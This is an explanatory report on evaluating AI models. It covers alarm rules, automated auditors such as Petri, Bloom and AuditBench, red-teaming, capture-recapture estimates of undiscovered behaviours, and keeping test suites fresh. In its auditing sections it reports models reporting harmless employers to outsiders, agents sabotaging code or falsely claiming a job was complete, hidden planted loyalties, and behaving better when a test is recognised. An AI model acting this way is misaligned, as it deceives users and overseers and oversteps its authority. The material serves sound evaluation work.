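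The remedy is to fit a trend to past readings, predict the next one, and set x_t to the actual score minus the predicted score, divided by the usual forecasting error. Bourazas recommends the same approach for correlated readings. An alarm then means that progress is faster than expected. Evaluators should leave the latest readings out of the fit, or a real acceleration will soon become part of the trend and be harder to detect.

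An alarm based on a moving baseline will never go off for a model that improves exactly on trend, even when the model crosses a danger threshold. A capability panel therefore also needs a fixed limit, set below the danger threshold by at least the progress that evaluators expect while they complete their full tests. For propensities, a fixed baseline usually makes more sense. If unauthorised break-ins become slightly more common with every release, evaluators should report that trend, and a forecast that allowed for it would make it look normal.

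### From an alarm to a response

An alarm is useful only if someone has agreed in advance to act on it. In a sequence adapted from outbreak investigations, evaluators confirm the signal, repeat the test, run the full suite, and notify those who can act. Each step needs a named person and a deadline, because false alarms make it tempting to wait for another reading.

Confirming an alarm can take a few hours. An evaluator reads the runs behind it and checks whether the scoring program, the grader, the tools or the model version has changed. The change most likely happened just after the running total, S, was last at zero, so the evaluator can start looking there, but this estimate is rough. In the textbook series, S was last at zero on the first reading, so the estimate would be the second reading, although the change came at the eighth.

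Incident reports need a different check, because one event can produce many of them. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's incident monitor for cases involving chatbots and self-harm, they found 77 entries for 2025. After removing duplicates and articles that discussed the problem in general, they had three individual cases left.

The repeat test has to use new runs, because evaluators noticed the original scores for being high, and part of that is probably luck. Testing the previous version at the same time helps. If both versions score higher than before, the cause is probably the test set-up and not the model. Evaluators should then try fresh items of the same kind, in case the old ones have leaked.

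In the invented population of 1,000 variants, a second panel with the same error rates, making mistakes independently of the first, would cut the 59 flagged variants to about 11, of which eight are dangerous. It would also clear one more dangerous variant by mistake, so one negative repeat test is not enough to close the case if the possible harm is severe.

Evaluators run the full suite on variants still under suspicion, with strong elicitation and enough runs to measure the rates in question. They should also test closely related models, since a fine-tune may have inherited the trait from its parent. If the signal came from an incident unlike any existing test item, someone first has to turn the incident report into a test.

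Notification should not always wait for the full results. Abraham and colleagues suggest legal deadlines for reporting incidents, from 24 hours for the most severe to 15 days for the mildest. A developer could apply this idea to test results by sending a provisional warning as soon as a serious signal reappears the first time the test is repeated, and limiting access to the model until the full results are in.

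Existing reporting duties cover only incidents. The EU requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to its AI Office, while reports on high-risk systems go to national authorities. California's law, and New York's from 2027, require a handful of frontier developers to report catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control. Mengesha and colleagues note that neither state requires the reports to be published. A developer may therefore keep a worrying test result to itself if no incident has occurred. The 2024 proposal for a national early-warning system would send such results to a coordinating office.

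Who should receive an alarm also depends on who can still act. After one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, the company suspended testing within nine days. Abraham and colleagues contrast this with deepfake programs, which users had copied thousands of times before any authority became involved, so nobody could recall them. The most urgent message about a hosted model goes to the company that runs it, while for a model with downloadable weights it goes to the people who must defend against it.

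After a repair, the running total can start at h/2 instead of zero, in case the repair did not work. With h = 5 and an alarm for shifts in either direction, this head start cuts the average time to detect a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 readings to 6.4, according to *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*. The average interval between false alarms shortens only from 465 readings to 430.

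## Finding dangerous behaviours that no existing test covers

A panel of sentinel tests can detect only the behaviours that its items elicit. Laboratories face the same limit with qPCR, a common test for known viruses. Its probes bind only to the genome of a pathogen specified in advance, so it frequently misses new ones. In metagenomic sequencing, laboratories instead read fragments of all the genetic material in a sample and compare them with reference databases. Fragments that match nothing may come from a new pathogen.

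This method produces far more data to sort. The think tank IFP proposes a US system, costing up to $100 million a year, that would collect billions of fragments each day and use software to pick a few hundred unusual ones for closer analysis. IFP estimates that sequencing nasal swabs from travellers at 20 airports would reveal a new respiratory pathogen before it had infected 0.015% of air travellers. An unfamiliar fragment is only a lead, though, and most will turn out to be harmless. For a known virus, qPCR remains the more direct test.

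An AI evaluation suite needs both targeted tests and open-ended search. Targeted tests measure a known behaviour using few resources and in the same way on every version. Open-ended search looks for any worrying behaviour across a wide range of situations, and what it finds can become new targeted tests. Leading developers already use both. The analogy with sequencing is imperfect because a virus is already in the sample, while a model's behaviour appears only when some situation evokes it, so searchers have to invent situations or take them from real use.

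The search for dangerous behaviours doesn't have to be representative, just as sentinel sites chosen for early warning don't. In the National Academies' *Forecasting, Surveillance, and Early Warning* (2026), Barbara Han describes how her team used biological traits to predict which bat species carry relatives of Ebola, and researchers then found new viruses in those species. Evaluators could similarly concentrate on models with new tools or wider permissions, as long as they don't treat the results as estimates of how common the behaviours are across all models.

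### Models that invent tasks

In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) had one model, the "scientist", write tasks for another, the "subject". The process starts from an archive of trivial tasks, such as repeating a greeting. In each round, the scientist sees a random selection from the archive and writes a new family of tasks as a computer program, including instructions and a scoring rule. It then compares the new family with the most similar tasks in the archive and discards it unless it is "interestingly new". The subject attempts each remaining task several times. Consistent success is recorded in the archive as a capability, and consistent failure as a failure mode.

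With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks in 25 groups, at about ten cents a task. GPT-4o solved a logic puzzle with 17 clues but failed to carry out three arithmetic operations in sequence. People recruited online judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. The automated scores agreed well with theirs but were slightly too generous. The F1 score, which counts both false passes and missed ones, was 0.86, where 1 is perfect. Agreement was lower on tasks that people rated very difficult, where people may have made some of the mistakes.

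*AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2024) gave GPT-4 a domain, such as history, and a goal, such as finding important topics on which models do badly. GPT-4 proposed topics and wrote questions about them using material that the tested model could not access, such as Wikipedia articles. It then used the tested model's accuracy on each topic to propose harder ones. A run cost about $15. Compared with benchmarks written by people, the questions drew 22% more errors, and the model rankings they produced had a 27% lower correlation with earlier rankings. People who checked the questions found errors in 5% of them.

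In its safety tests, AutoBencher looked for kinds of harmful request that models fail to refuse. Models complied with 38% of its requests, compared with 28% of those in HarmBench, an existing set. One weakness was failing to refuse harmful requests disguised as philosophy, such as a question about using the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics to manipulate people. People judged 98.4% of AutoBencher's requests harmful.

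A model can't propose tasks it would never think of, and Lu and colleagues' results support this objection. Repeated searches with GPT-4o as the scientist ended with much the same collection of tasks. But when Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced it as the scientist, with GPT-4o still the subject, the search produced 2,873 tasks, including many in areas that GPT-4o had left empty. The repeated runs agreed because they had the same scientist, so their agreement doesn't show that they had found nearly everything. In AutoBencher, GPT-4 also tended to propose well-known topics. For knowledge questions, a filter removed any topic whose Wikipedia article had fewer than 500,000 views, which would exclude obscure but dangerous subjects.

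Using several models as scientists, as Lu and colleagues recommend, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because developers train their models on much of the same text. Both studies also used models that are now old. They tested mainly single answers to written questions, whereas many dangerous behaviours require an agent, tools and a longer sequence of events.

### Automated auditors

In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, an automated auditor for longer interactions. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a short description of a situation to explore. An auditor model plans the scenario, plays the user and simulates the tools that the tested model tries to use. It can also rewind the conversation and try another path. A judge model scores each transcript for traits such as deception, and people read the most worrying transcripts.

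The first trial covered 14 models and 111 seeds. In some scenarios, a model with a routine office job came across evidence of wrongdoing by its employer, and several models tried to report it to outsiders. Some did so even when the "wrongdoing" was plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in candy. Anthropic then changed one circumstance at a time and found that the models reported wrongdoing less often when they had less freedom to act or when the company's leaders were not involved in it.

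Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) raised the number of seeds to 181. Two auditors ran each seed and three judges scored each transcript, which gave 1,086 sets of scores per model. These scores can be used to rank models, but they do not measure how often models misbehave in use. Anthropic points out that the scores' absolute size depends on how many seeds could bring out a given behaviour, which is largely arbitrary.

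Models that recognise a test may behave better in it. Petri 2.0 therefore has a classifier that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages, and Anthropic also edited the seeds. Together, these changes cut the rate at which Claude models said they were being tested by a median of 47.3%. But the more realistic scenarios also hid the opportunity to misbehave among mundane details, and some models missed it. A lower score for taking drastic action unasked could therefore mean that the model missed the opportunity.

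Petri has since reached version 3, which has an add-on for testing a model with its real system prompt and surrounding software. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5 and has handed its development to the non-profit Meridian Labs.

Petri is used for exploration, while its companion *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) measures one behaviour that a researcher has already chosen. Bloom works in four stages. In the first, a model studies a description of the behaviour and any example transcripts. The second stage invents scenarios, the third plays them out with the tested model, and in the fourth a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of transcripts that score at least 7. The researchers built tests for four behaviours in a few days and ran them on 16 models.

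Bloom's developers tested several models as judges against 40 transcripts they had labelled by hand. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with their scores. That figure may overstate the agreement, because they had refined the judging instructions partly on that model's mistakes. They also gave ten models secret instructions to behave oddly, and Bloom distinguished nine of them from the ordinary versions. The tenth had been told to promote itself, but the ordinary model did so just as often.

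The results depended on which model acted as the auditor, running the scenarios. For a quirk called "increasing pep", the average scores of the odd and ordinary models differed by about six points with other auditors, but by only one with GPT-5. An evaluator who had used only GPT-5 might have concluded that the quirk was barely present.

Auditors may also refuse the role they are assigned. *ANCHOR* (2026) uses auditors that pose as malicious users of command-line agents. It reports that existing auditors either refuse to do this or fail to get the agent to do harmful work, which makes estimates of catastrophic risk too low.

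Planted behaviours give a more direct test of whether auditors find what is there. *AuditBench* (Conmy, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, that it does not admit to when asked. The most effective tools for the paper's auditing agent used other models to generate varied prompts. Success depended heavily on the training method, with models trained on synthetic documents easier to audit than those trained on demonstrations. Nobody knows which of these a naturally occurring behaviour resembles more, so auditors can't assume they would have the same success rate on behaviours that weren't planted.

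### What people add

In human red-teaming, people try to make a model misbehave. They start with access to the model and some idea of what could go wrong, adapt to its answers, and end with transcripts and an explanation of why the transcripts matter. People also find failures by accident. Lu and colleagues mention the well-known case of chatbots miscounting the letter "r" in "strawberry", which people discovered through ordinary trial and error.

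A person can draw on knowledge that a model lacks or won't use, such as how fraud works in a particular office. But people are slow and rarely record their failed attempts, so ten successes could come from 20 attempts or 2,000. Their judgement also needs checking, ideally by a second person who scores the transcripts without seeing the first person's verdict.

With automated auditors, part of this work is now writing seeds. Anthropic advises researchers to list many possible behaviours, including implausible ones, and to draw on real incidents and conversations with colleagues. Researchers then try rough seeds on several models, sometimes including older ones that misbehave more readily, and revise the seeds after reading the transcripts. Models may also take over some of this work. *AlphaPetri*, a small pilot posted on a forum, reports that seeds developed by a model matched those written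 by people. Matching them on average does not show that the model would think of the same unusual dangers as people would.

Case studies remain a useful product of this work. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier agents that sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled material and coached whistleblowers. Each case shows that a behaviour can occur and gives evaluators something specific to measure.

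### Searching real use

Real conversations contain situations that neither researchers nor models would invent. Anthropic's Clio groups similar conversations so that analysts can see patterns without reading individual chats. According to *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a model first summarises an aspect of each conversation, usually the user's request, and leaves out personal details. Software then clusters similar summaries and removes clusters with few chats or users. A model grades the description of each remaining cluster from 1 to 5 for privacy. The resulting clusters show what people use the system for. If a large cluster involves agents reconciling bank statements and the suite has no items on that task, evaluators can add some.

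Removing small clusters protects privacy but also discards rare uses. In a sample of a million conversations, with a minimum of 50 per cluster, a use that occurs less than once in 20,000 conversations would normally disappear. A cluster of requests doesn't show how the model responded to them. Some private details may also survive, as *Clio* (2024) acknowledges, especially if several safeguards fail on the same conversations. *CLIOPATRA* studies ways to extract these details from Clio's output.

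Other methods look for misbehaviour more directly. OpenAI uses judge models to search past ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood worsened, consider whether the model caused it, and group the results by theme. This could reveal a problem that nobody had named, but only if users noticed it. It could miss successful deception, because a deceived user's mood may not worsen.

Williams and colleagues address the same problem before release by simulating deployment, replaying real conversations with an unreleased model. They say coverage then depends on simulating enough conversations and having an audit sensitive enough to spot misbehaviour in them. The realism seems to help, since for GPT-5.4 they correctly predicted the direction of large changes 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a baseline built from challenging prompts. Agents are the hardest case because their behaviour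 depends on files, connected services and other things outside the conversation, which are difficult to recreate.

Replaying old conversations can't show what people will do with an ability that no earlier model had, so evaluators still need invented scenarios. Outside evaluators also generally lack access to private conversations. OpenAI has examined whether WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, could serve as a substitute.

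### Turning a finding into a permanent test

Anthropic's researchers recommend using Petri to discover a behaviour and Bloom to measure it. The fuller sequence below adapts the steps of an outbreak investigation and is not an established standard. Suppose an auditor finds a transcript in which an agent was asked to summarise three sales files. One was missing, but the agent reported that the job was finished.

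The first step is a case definition. A run could count as a case if

- the job needs a file that is missing or that the agent cannot open
- the agent does not obtain the same data elsewhere
- its final message presents the job as complete and does not mention the problem.

Evaluators have to decide whether the definition includes borderline runs, such as one in which the agent mentions the missing file early on but omits it from the final message. Including such runs makes the definition more sensitive but less specific. Evaluators can treat a misleading final message as a suspected case, then confirm it using the computer's record of which files were available. No such record exists for flattery or manipulation, so the definition would depend entirely on a reader's judgement.

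Evaluators then try to reproduce the case with the same version and tools. If six of 20 new runs show the behaviour, the original was not a fluke. They should also restore the file to check that the agent can do the job, and change one circumstance at a time, as Anthropic did with whistleblowing. For example, if the behaviour disappears when the user stops asking for a one-line report, that would suggest that the agent left out the bad news because the format was too short to include it.

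To estimate how often a behaviour occurs, evaluators need to test the agent on many different jobs and exclude the original run from the count. Suppose the agent hides the problem in 8% of jobs with a missing file. If one real job in 200 has a missing file, the agent would hide a missing file in about one real job in 2,500. Evaluators can measure the 8% with a suite built from scenarios, but they need records of real use to find the one in 200.

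The permanent items should vary the type of file, the kind of job and the reason for the failure, such as an empty file or a refused password. Some items need every file in place, because otherwise an agent that always reports missing files would get a perfect score. Bloom can produce variations automatically, but at one of its settings it makes 50 items from only ten scenarios, and evaluators should count those 50 items as ten.

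The scoring rule can combine a program that checks the files with a judge model that reads the final message. People should label a sample that includes borderline cases, since Gupta and colleagues found that judges and humans disagreed partly because some transcripts were highly technical and partly because they interpreted things differently. Even if the judge and the human labels agreed on 40 out of 40 transcripts, the error rate could still be about 7%, by the formula for clean records.

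Evaluators should decide in advance what rule they will use to retire the test. One possible rule is to remove the items from the main suite after three successive model versions each complete 300 runs without a case, if newly written items give the same result. Each clean set of runs puts the rate of the behaviour below about 1% under those conditions. Evaluators should keep the case definition and run a few items occasionally, because a later change in training could bring the behaviour back. If models have learned to recognise the old items, evaluators should replace them and keep testing.

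### Estimating how much remains unseen

No search can show that nothing was missed. The overlap between two searches might still indicate how much is left. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by marking the animals they catch, releasing them, and counting how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. If the second catch includes half of the marked animals, it probably includes about half of the population. With a small correction known as Chapman's formula, which *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) applies to two searches for citations, the estimate is

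N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of behaviours each search found, and m is the number both found. If one search finds 30 dangerous behaviours, another finds 20, and 12 are the same, N is about 49. The searches have found 38 different behaviours, so about 11 would remain undiscovered.

The formula assumes that a behaviour found by the first search is as likely as the others to be found by the second. The invented cases in the table all have 100 behaviours to find, and the assumption holds only in the first case.

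| Situation | Found by each search | Found by both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each search has a 50% chance of finding any behaviour | 50 | 25 | 99 |
| 20 behaviours are easy (90% chance) and 80 are hard (5%) | 22 | 16 | 30 |
| Neither search can find 50 of them; each has a 60% chance of finding any of the rest | 30 | 18 | 50 |
| Each search finds 60% of the behaviours in its own half and 10% in the other | 35 | 6 | 184 |

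In the second case, the searches have found 28 behaviours, and the formula implies that only about two remain, when 72 do. The easy behaviours create a large overlap that makes the search look nearly complete. This case is probably the most common in AI testing. Snyk (2026), a security company, had a model scan the same code five times and examined 161 reports that did not match its reference list. Eighty appeared in only one of the five runs, and 22 appeared in all five. If every report had the same chance of appearing, we would expect fewer than one to appear in all five runs, given how many appeared only once.

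A related experiment shows that estimates of what went unseen depend heavily on which sources are combined. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) used overlapping logs to estimate how many of an agent's actions had gone unrecorded, in a set-up where the true number was known. Combining activity logs with a record of the final state of the environment gave a 95% interval that contained the true number in 269 of 277 usable runs. (A further 23 runs failed integrity checks.) With only the two activity logs, which tended to lose data at the same time, the interval contained the true number in ten runs. Two auditors built on similar models resemble the two activity logs, since they are likely to miss the same behaviours. Combining an auditor with human red-teamers or user reports should work better, though nobody has shown that it works well enough.

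In simulations where records of certain actions were a fifth more likely to be lost, only 19% of the intervals contained the true number, yet they were barely wider than before, so their width didn't reveal the problem. Theodoro also found that imprecise matching of records could ruin the estimate. Behaviours have no identification numbers, so someone has to decide whether "hid a missing file" and "falsely claimed success" are one behaviour or two. Merging different behaviours tends to increase the overlap and lower the estimate, which is another reason to write case definitions first.

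According to Theodoro, researchers have used capture-recapture to estimate the completeness of security audits by language models. The method comes from ecology, and its application here to dangerous behaviours in general is only illustrative. If two broad searches find few of the same behaviours, that is a good reason to keep looking, but a large overlap is only weak evidence that the search is complete.

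Evaluators may care less about how many behaviours remain unseen than about how often users will meet one. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) addresses this question for software defects with the ratio s/n, where n is the number of observations and s is the number of defects seen exactly once. Finding many defects only once suggests that there are more to come. For an AI agent, evaluators could review 10,000 randomly chosen real jobs and count all the clean ones as one class. If three kinds of misbehaviour appear exactly once, s/n is 0.03%, which means that about 300 jobs in a million would involve a kind of misbehaviour not yet seen.

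On average, s/n slightly overstates the true figure, so the paper calls it an upper bound, but a single estimate can still be too low. In the paper's simulation of 20 equally common defects and 25 observations, s/n was at least as high as the true figure in only 53% of samples. The observations must come from genuine use if the ratio is to estimate how often users would encounter something new. Applied to an auditor's transcripts, it estimates only how often that auditor would find something new, which can help evaluators decide when to stop a search. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, about 20% of the scientist's proposals were still new after 5,000 rounds, so that search was far from exhausted.

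The ratio also doesn't measure severity. A catastrophic but extremely rare behaviour adds almost nothing to the chance that the next job shows something new. To find such behaviours, evaluators have to build situations that would trigger them.

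## Producing new test items and keeping them out of training data

Evaluators have to keep building such situations as old items lose their value. They can collect material that appeared after a model's training data ended, generate variants by rule, draw unseen items from a large private bank, or pay people to write new ones. For the suite of 100 simulated servers, that could mean planting newly disclosed security flaws, rearranging old servers, keeping several thousand unpublished servers in reserve, or hiring professional hackers to design new ones. Researchers already use all four methods, though mostly to test general knowledge, mathematics and programming rather than dangerous abilities.

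### Collecting material newer than the model

*LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) is a suite of about 1,000 questions, updated every month. For one kind of question, a program inserts common spelling mistakes into the abstract of a newly posted research paper. The model has to correct them and change nothing else. The original abstract is the answer key, so no person or model has to judge the answer. Other questions are adapted from recent mathematics competition problems, tables from new public datasets and plot summaries of new films.

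Each update replaces about a sixth of the questions, so the whole suite turns over in roughly six months. The maintainers first replace the oldest tasks and those that are easiest for models, and they aim for tasks on which the top models succeed 30–70% of the time. They withhold new questions for a month, which keeps about a sixth of the suite private at any time. To limit the work, they keep at most 50 models on the leaderboard and run about 200 questions a month on each. No model reached 70% at first, but the leading scores later clustered near 79% despite the updates.

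The original title of the *LiveBench* paper called the suite "contamination-free", but White and colleagues now call it "contamination-limited". The original title still heads UK Government BEIS's *LiveBench* page in a library of evaluations.

LiveCodeBench, a programming suite, keeps its old problems but labels each with its contest date. According to the wiki systems-analysis.ru, evaluators can then restrict a test to problems published after a model's training data ended. Evaluators can also use the dates to check for contamination. White and colleagues cite research on Codeforces, a programming-contest site, where models did much worse on problems published after their training data ended. On earlier problems, the models' success closely tracked how often a problem appeared on GitHub.

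SWE-bench-Live applies the same idea to repairs of open-source software. Each new item needs a working copy of the project and tests that fail before the repair and pass after it. These items can have the same faults as SWE-bench Verified, because the hidden tests still come from one programmer's solution.

*How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?*, by Liang, Yu and colleagues, describes ArxivRoll, which automates the whole process. A program turns passages from newly posted research papers into multiple-choice questions. The model has to put shuffled sentences in order, fill gaps, or pick the passage that comes next. The researchers plan a new edition every six months. They use each edition once, then publish it and mark it as expired.

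To check the questions, they generated the computer-science test 32 times from the same papers. The scores of one small model, Llama 3 8B, had a standard deviation of less than one point. This is weak evidence of quality, because a model that guesses also gets steady scores, and Llama 3 8B scored about 23% on the sentence-ordering questions in that field, where guessing among four options would earn 25%. The model rankings are better evidence, because they correlated at between 0.61 and 0.76 with those of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers.

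Liang and colleagues also wanted to measure how much public tests overstate ability. For a public and a private test in the same field, their "rugged score" is

2(P − C) / (P + C)

where P is the model's score on the public test and C its score on the private one. A model with 80% on the public test and 40% on the private one gets 0.67. They read a high value as a sign of contamination, but a harder private test would produce one too. So would a technical failure. The researchers cut off answers after 50 tokens (words or parts of words) and accepted only exact matches, which probably explains why the model Phi-4-Reasoning scored 1–3%, far below guessing. The model with the highest rugged score in their results, Qwen2.5-72B, scored 20.5% on ordering sentences from computer-science papers, which is also below guessing.

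### Why a new date is not enough

A newly written question can still test knowledge that a model saw in training. Wu, Pan and colleagues (2025) argue in *AntiLeakBench* that suites such as LiveBench rely on recent dates without verifying that the knowledge in a question is absent from the training data. Similarly, a security flaw disclosed last week may be a familiar programming mistake in a new product. A model that exploits it has applied a known attack to an unfamiliar target. That ability is dangerous enough to measure, but it doesn't show that the model can discover a new kind of attack.

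Training cut-offs are also imprecise. In tests by Wu and colleagues, some models did worse on events from shortly before their stated cut-off, probably because news sites and encyclopaedias take time to cover an event fully. The opposite error, in which a model already knows about an event dated after its cut-off, does more harm because the test item is not new to the model. The paper illustrates its method with the footballer Lionel Messi's move to Inter Miami, which has a start date of 15 July 2023. Messi had announced the move in early June, so a model whose training data ended on 30 June could already have learned about it.

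Whether an item is fresh also depends on the model being tested. Liang and colleagues ran the 2024b edition of ArxivRoll on models released in 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2. Their training data may have included the papers the questions were drawn from, even if it did not include the questions themselves.

AntiLeakBench looks for facts that have changed instead of documents that are new. Its source is Wikidata, a public database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as a player, "member of sports team" and a club. The process has four steps:

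- A program finds facts whose object changed after the model's cut-off, and skips those where the new object is the same as the old one.
- It looks up a version of the Wikipedia article from after the change.
- It checks that the article's summary names both the subject and the new object.
- It fills in a question template and gives the model the article to answer from. In the multiple-choice format, one wrong option is the outdated answer.

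People who checked a sample found about 97% of the answers correct and 97–99% of the articles suitable. Updating the suite requires only rerunning the program on the latest copy of Wikidata.

Most models did worse on facts that changed after their cut-off. Mistral-Nemo's share of correct choices fell from 91.0% to 85.5%, while its share of outdated choices rose from 6.4% to 13.3%. Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination inflates scores on older facts, but this may explain only part of the gap. The model's memory also lowers its scores on newer facts, because what it learned in training contradicts the article. A model with no knowledge of the player might score somewhere in between.

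The method covers only questions about recorded facts. Wu and colleagues say it would be hard to extend to writing code, because nobody can easily identify all the knowledge a programming task contains. Breaking into a server presents the same difficulty.

### Generating variants by rule

LiveBench also includes puzzles that a program can produce in almost unlimited numbers. In a zebra puzzle, several people stand in line, each with a different nationality, food and hobby, and the solver uses clues to work out who has which. A generator can choose the arrangement first and derive the clues from it, so the answer is known from the start.

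A generator of simulated servers could similarly vary the user names, the network layout and the location of the flaw. A program would validate each new server by running a reference attack, repairing the flaw, and confirming that the attack no longer works. This check would catch flaws that no intruder could use but would miss an unintended easier way in, so people would still need to read some of the successful runs.

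How much a variant helps depends on what has changed. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination*, distinguish exact contamination, where the training data contain the test item itself, from syntactic contamination, where they contain a reworded version. They acknowledge a debate about whether syntactic contamination should count, because recall and reasoning are hard to separate, but they count it. On that view, rewording a leaked question does little to make it fresh. Changing the numbers helps more, since the model has to work out a new answer. But a model that has trained on thousands of puzzles from one generator may have learned a method that works only on that generator's puzzles. Evaluators can check for this by writing a different generator for the same skill and comparing the model's scores on the two.

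Liang and colleagues object that rule-based suites cover only narrow fields. Language models can produce variants of a wider range of material, but Wu and colleagues warn that the models may introduce mistakes and biases.

### Drawing samples from a large bank

If a question bank is much larger than a single test, evaluators can draw a new sample each time. For *LLMEval-Fair*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) collected homework and examination questions from Chinese universities, using non-public documents where possible. More than 30 graduate students screened the questions, with two reviewers for each, and kept 78,009. A language model then expanded these to more than 220,000, for instance by turning a multiple-choice question with four options into four fill-in-the-blank questions. In a comparison, the models ranked in the same order on original and expanded questions and had similar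 average scores, though this does not show that every variant is correct.

Each run uses 1,000 questions, about 100 from each of ten subjects. The system removes the answers and sends the questions one at a time, so nobody can download the question bank in bulk. LLMEval, the research group at Fudan University that runs the suite, gives an institution's models different questions in later evaluations. GPT-4o grades each answer from 0 to 3. Its agreement with human experts was 0.907 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1.

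Zhang and colleagues tested nearly 60 models over 30 months. Drawing new samples or increasing the sample to 2,000 or 4,000 questions did not change the rankings, so random sampling added little noise. However, drawing new samples from a bank of fixed difficulty did not prevent saturation, and the leading models all ended up at around 90 out of 100. The researchers attribute this ceiling to limits in how current models are built, but faulty questions or strict grading could also explain it.

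Their evidence that the bank had not leaked is mixed. They hid part of each of 1,000 questions and counted how often a model could fill it in within three attempts. Five of the six models succeeded less often on the bank than on either of two public Chinese tests. DeepSeek-V3, for example, completed 80 questions from the bank, compared with 136 and 153 from the public tests. But Claude Sonnet 4 completed 179 from the bank, as many as from a public English test, and o3-mini completed more from the bank than from any public test. A model can sometimes guess a missing phrase without having seen it, so these counts alone cannot establish which questions were in the training data.

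Limits on reuse should apply to original questions and not only to their variants. The bank has about 2.8 items per original. Suppose one developer submits ten models and each is tested on three samples of 1,000 items, with no item ever repeated. The developer's servers will then have received 30,000 items. If all originals have the same number of variants, about 23% of the remaining items share an original with one of these.

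### Commissioning new items

Experts can write items that no existing source contains, as mathematicians did for FrontierMath. On Dynabench, a platform that Facebook's researchers launched in 2020, writers tried out questions on a model and looked for ones it got wrong. Other people then checked that the mistake was the model's and not the writer's. When a better model became available, the organisers could start another round against it instead of waiting for a scheduled update.

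LLMEval-Logic (2026), a suite from LLMEval, combines this approach with automatic checks. People write logic problems based on real-world stories and translate them into formal logic. Each translation is audited using both a checklist and a solver, a program that works out what follows from a set of logical statements. AI agents then make the problems harder and discard those that remain too easy. The best of 14 models solved 37.5% of the resulting hard set.

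Keeping only the items a model gets wrong raises the share of faulty ones, because faulty items look hard. Suppose writers produce 1,000 items, of which 50 have a wrong answer key. A model solves 80% of the 950 sound items and is marked wrong on all 50 faulty ones. If the maintainers keep only the failures, they have 190 sound items and 50 faulty ones, and the faulty share has risen from 5% to 21%. With a model that solves 95% of the sound items, more than half of the remaining items would be faulty. Maintainers should therefore check items after selection, and more thoroughly as models improve.

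The selection can also distort comparisons between models. Items chosen because one model failed them make that model look worse than an equally good one with different weaknesses. Maintainers can reduce this effect by using several models to select items, or by including some items chosen without looking at any model's answers.

### Which suites are still fresh in 2026

Refreshing a suite takes continuing work, and some maintainers stop doing it. Wu and colleagues noted in 2025 that RealTimeQA and KoLA, two suites designed for regular updates, had barely changed recently. LiveBench has lasted longer. *Position* (2026), a paper about the evidence behind claims of record performance, describes LiveBench's monthly updates and counts 21 datasets in seven categories, compared with 18 tasks in six categories in the 2024 LiveBench paper.

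| Suite | Planned refresh | Latest state |
|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | A sixth of the questions each month | *Position* describes monthly updates in May 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench | New problems added in successive releases | The sixth release was still the latest in July 2026 |
| ArxivRoll | A new edition every six months | Published results cover only the 2024b edition |
| AntiLeakBench | Whenever someone reruns the program | Published tests cover changes up to mid-2024 |
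| LLMEval-Fair | A new sample for every run | Latest results date from December 2025, and the full bank is now public |

The last change, making the question bank public, removes the suite's main protection. The abstract of the July conference paper, *LLMEval-Fair* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), still describes the bank as proprietary, but the project's own description, *LLMEval-Fair*, states that the complete dataset is available for download. Publication lets others check the questions and repeat the study. However, models trained from now on will be tested on public questions, even when those questions are drawn at random from the bank. The group plans to expand the bank to a million questions, which could restore some protection if it keeps the new ones private.

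### Keeping items out of training data

A canary string is a unique sequence of characters that maintainers put in the files of a test suite. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove any document that contains it. If a model can reproduce the string, its training data almost certainly included it. BIG-bench, a large public suite, uses a canary string.

Chen and colleagues point out that canary strings work only if developers look for them, and cannot stop a developer who wants to train on the test. The strings also fail when someone copies a question to a forum without them. Developers can also search for the text of the items, but exact matching misses reworded copies, and Chen and colleagues cite evidence that small changes in wording can defeat even advanced filters. Liang and colleagues mention an experiment in which a 13-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on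 reworded test items matched GPT-4 on a well-known knowledge test.

Encrypting the files protects them better against accidental collection, because a web crawler gets only meaningless characters. Maintainers then have to protect the key. If they publish it next to the files to help other researchers, an agent with a web browser and a command line could decrypt the test while taking it.

Maintainers can also keep items off the internet. LLMEval-Logic holds back a fifth of its items as a private test set. If a model does much better on the public items, it may have trained on them. This comparison needs a large private set. The public release includes 196 basic items, so the private fifth would contain about 49 of the same kind. For a model that solves about half of the items, the gap between the two sets would need to be about 16 points to be statistically significant.

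Testing a commercial model sends every private question to its developer, because the model runs on the developer's servers. An access agreement can forbid the developer from storing the questions, training on them or letting staff read them, and can require it to delete any logs. The evaluator usually has to trust the developer to comply. An agreement can also give one developer more access to the items than its competitors have, as with OpenAI and FrontierMath. With open-weight models, evaluators can keep the questions private by running the models on their own computers.

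A technical alternative is confidential computing, in which protected hardware runs the test without showing the items to the developer or the model's parameters to the evaluator. Chen and colleagues describe one such proposal, TRUCE. It requires more computation, and somebody still has to manage the keys.

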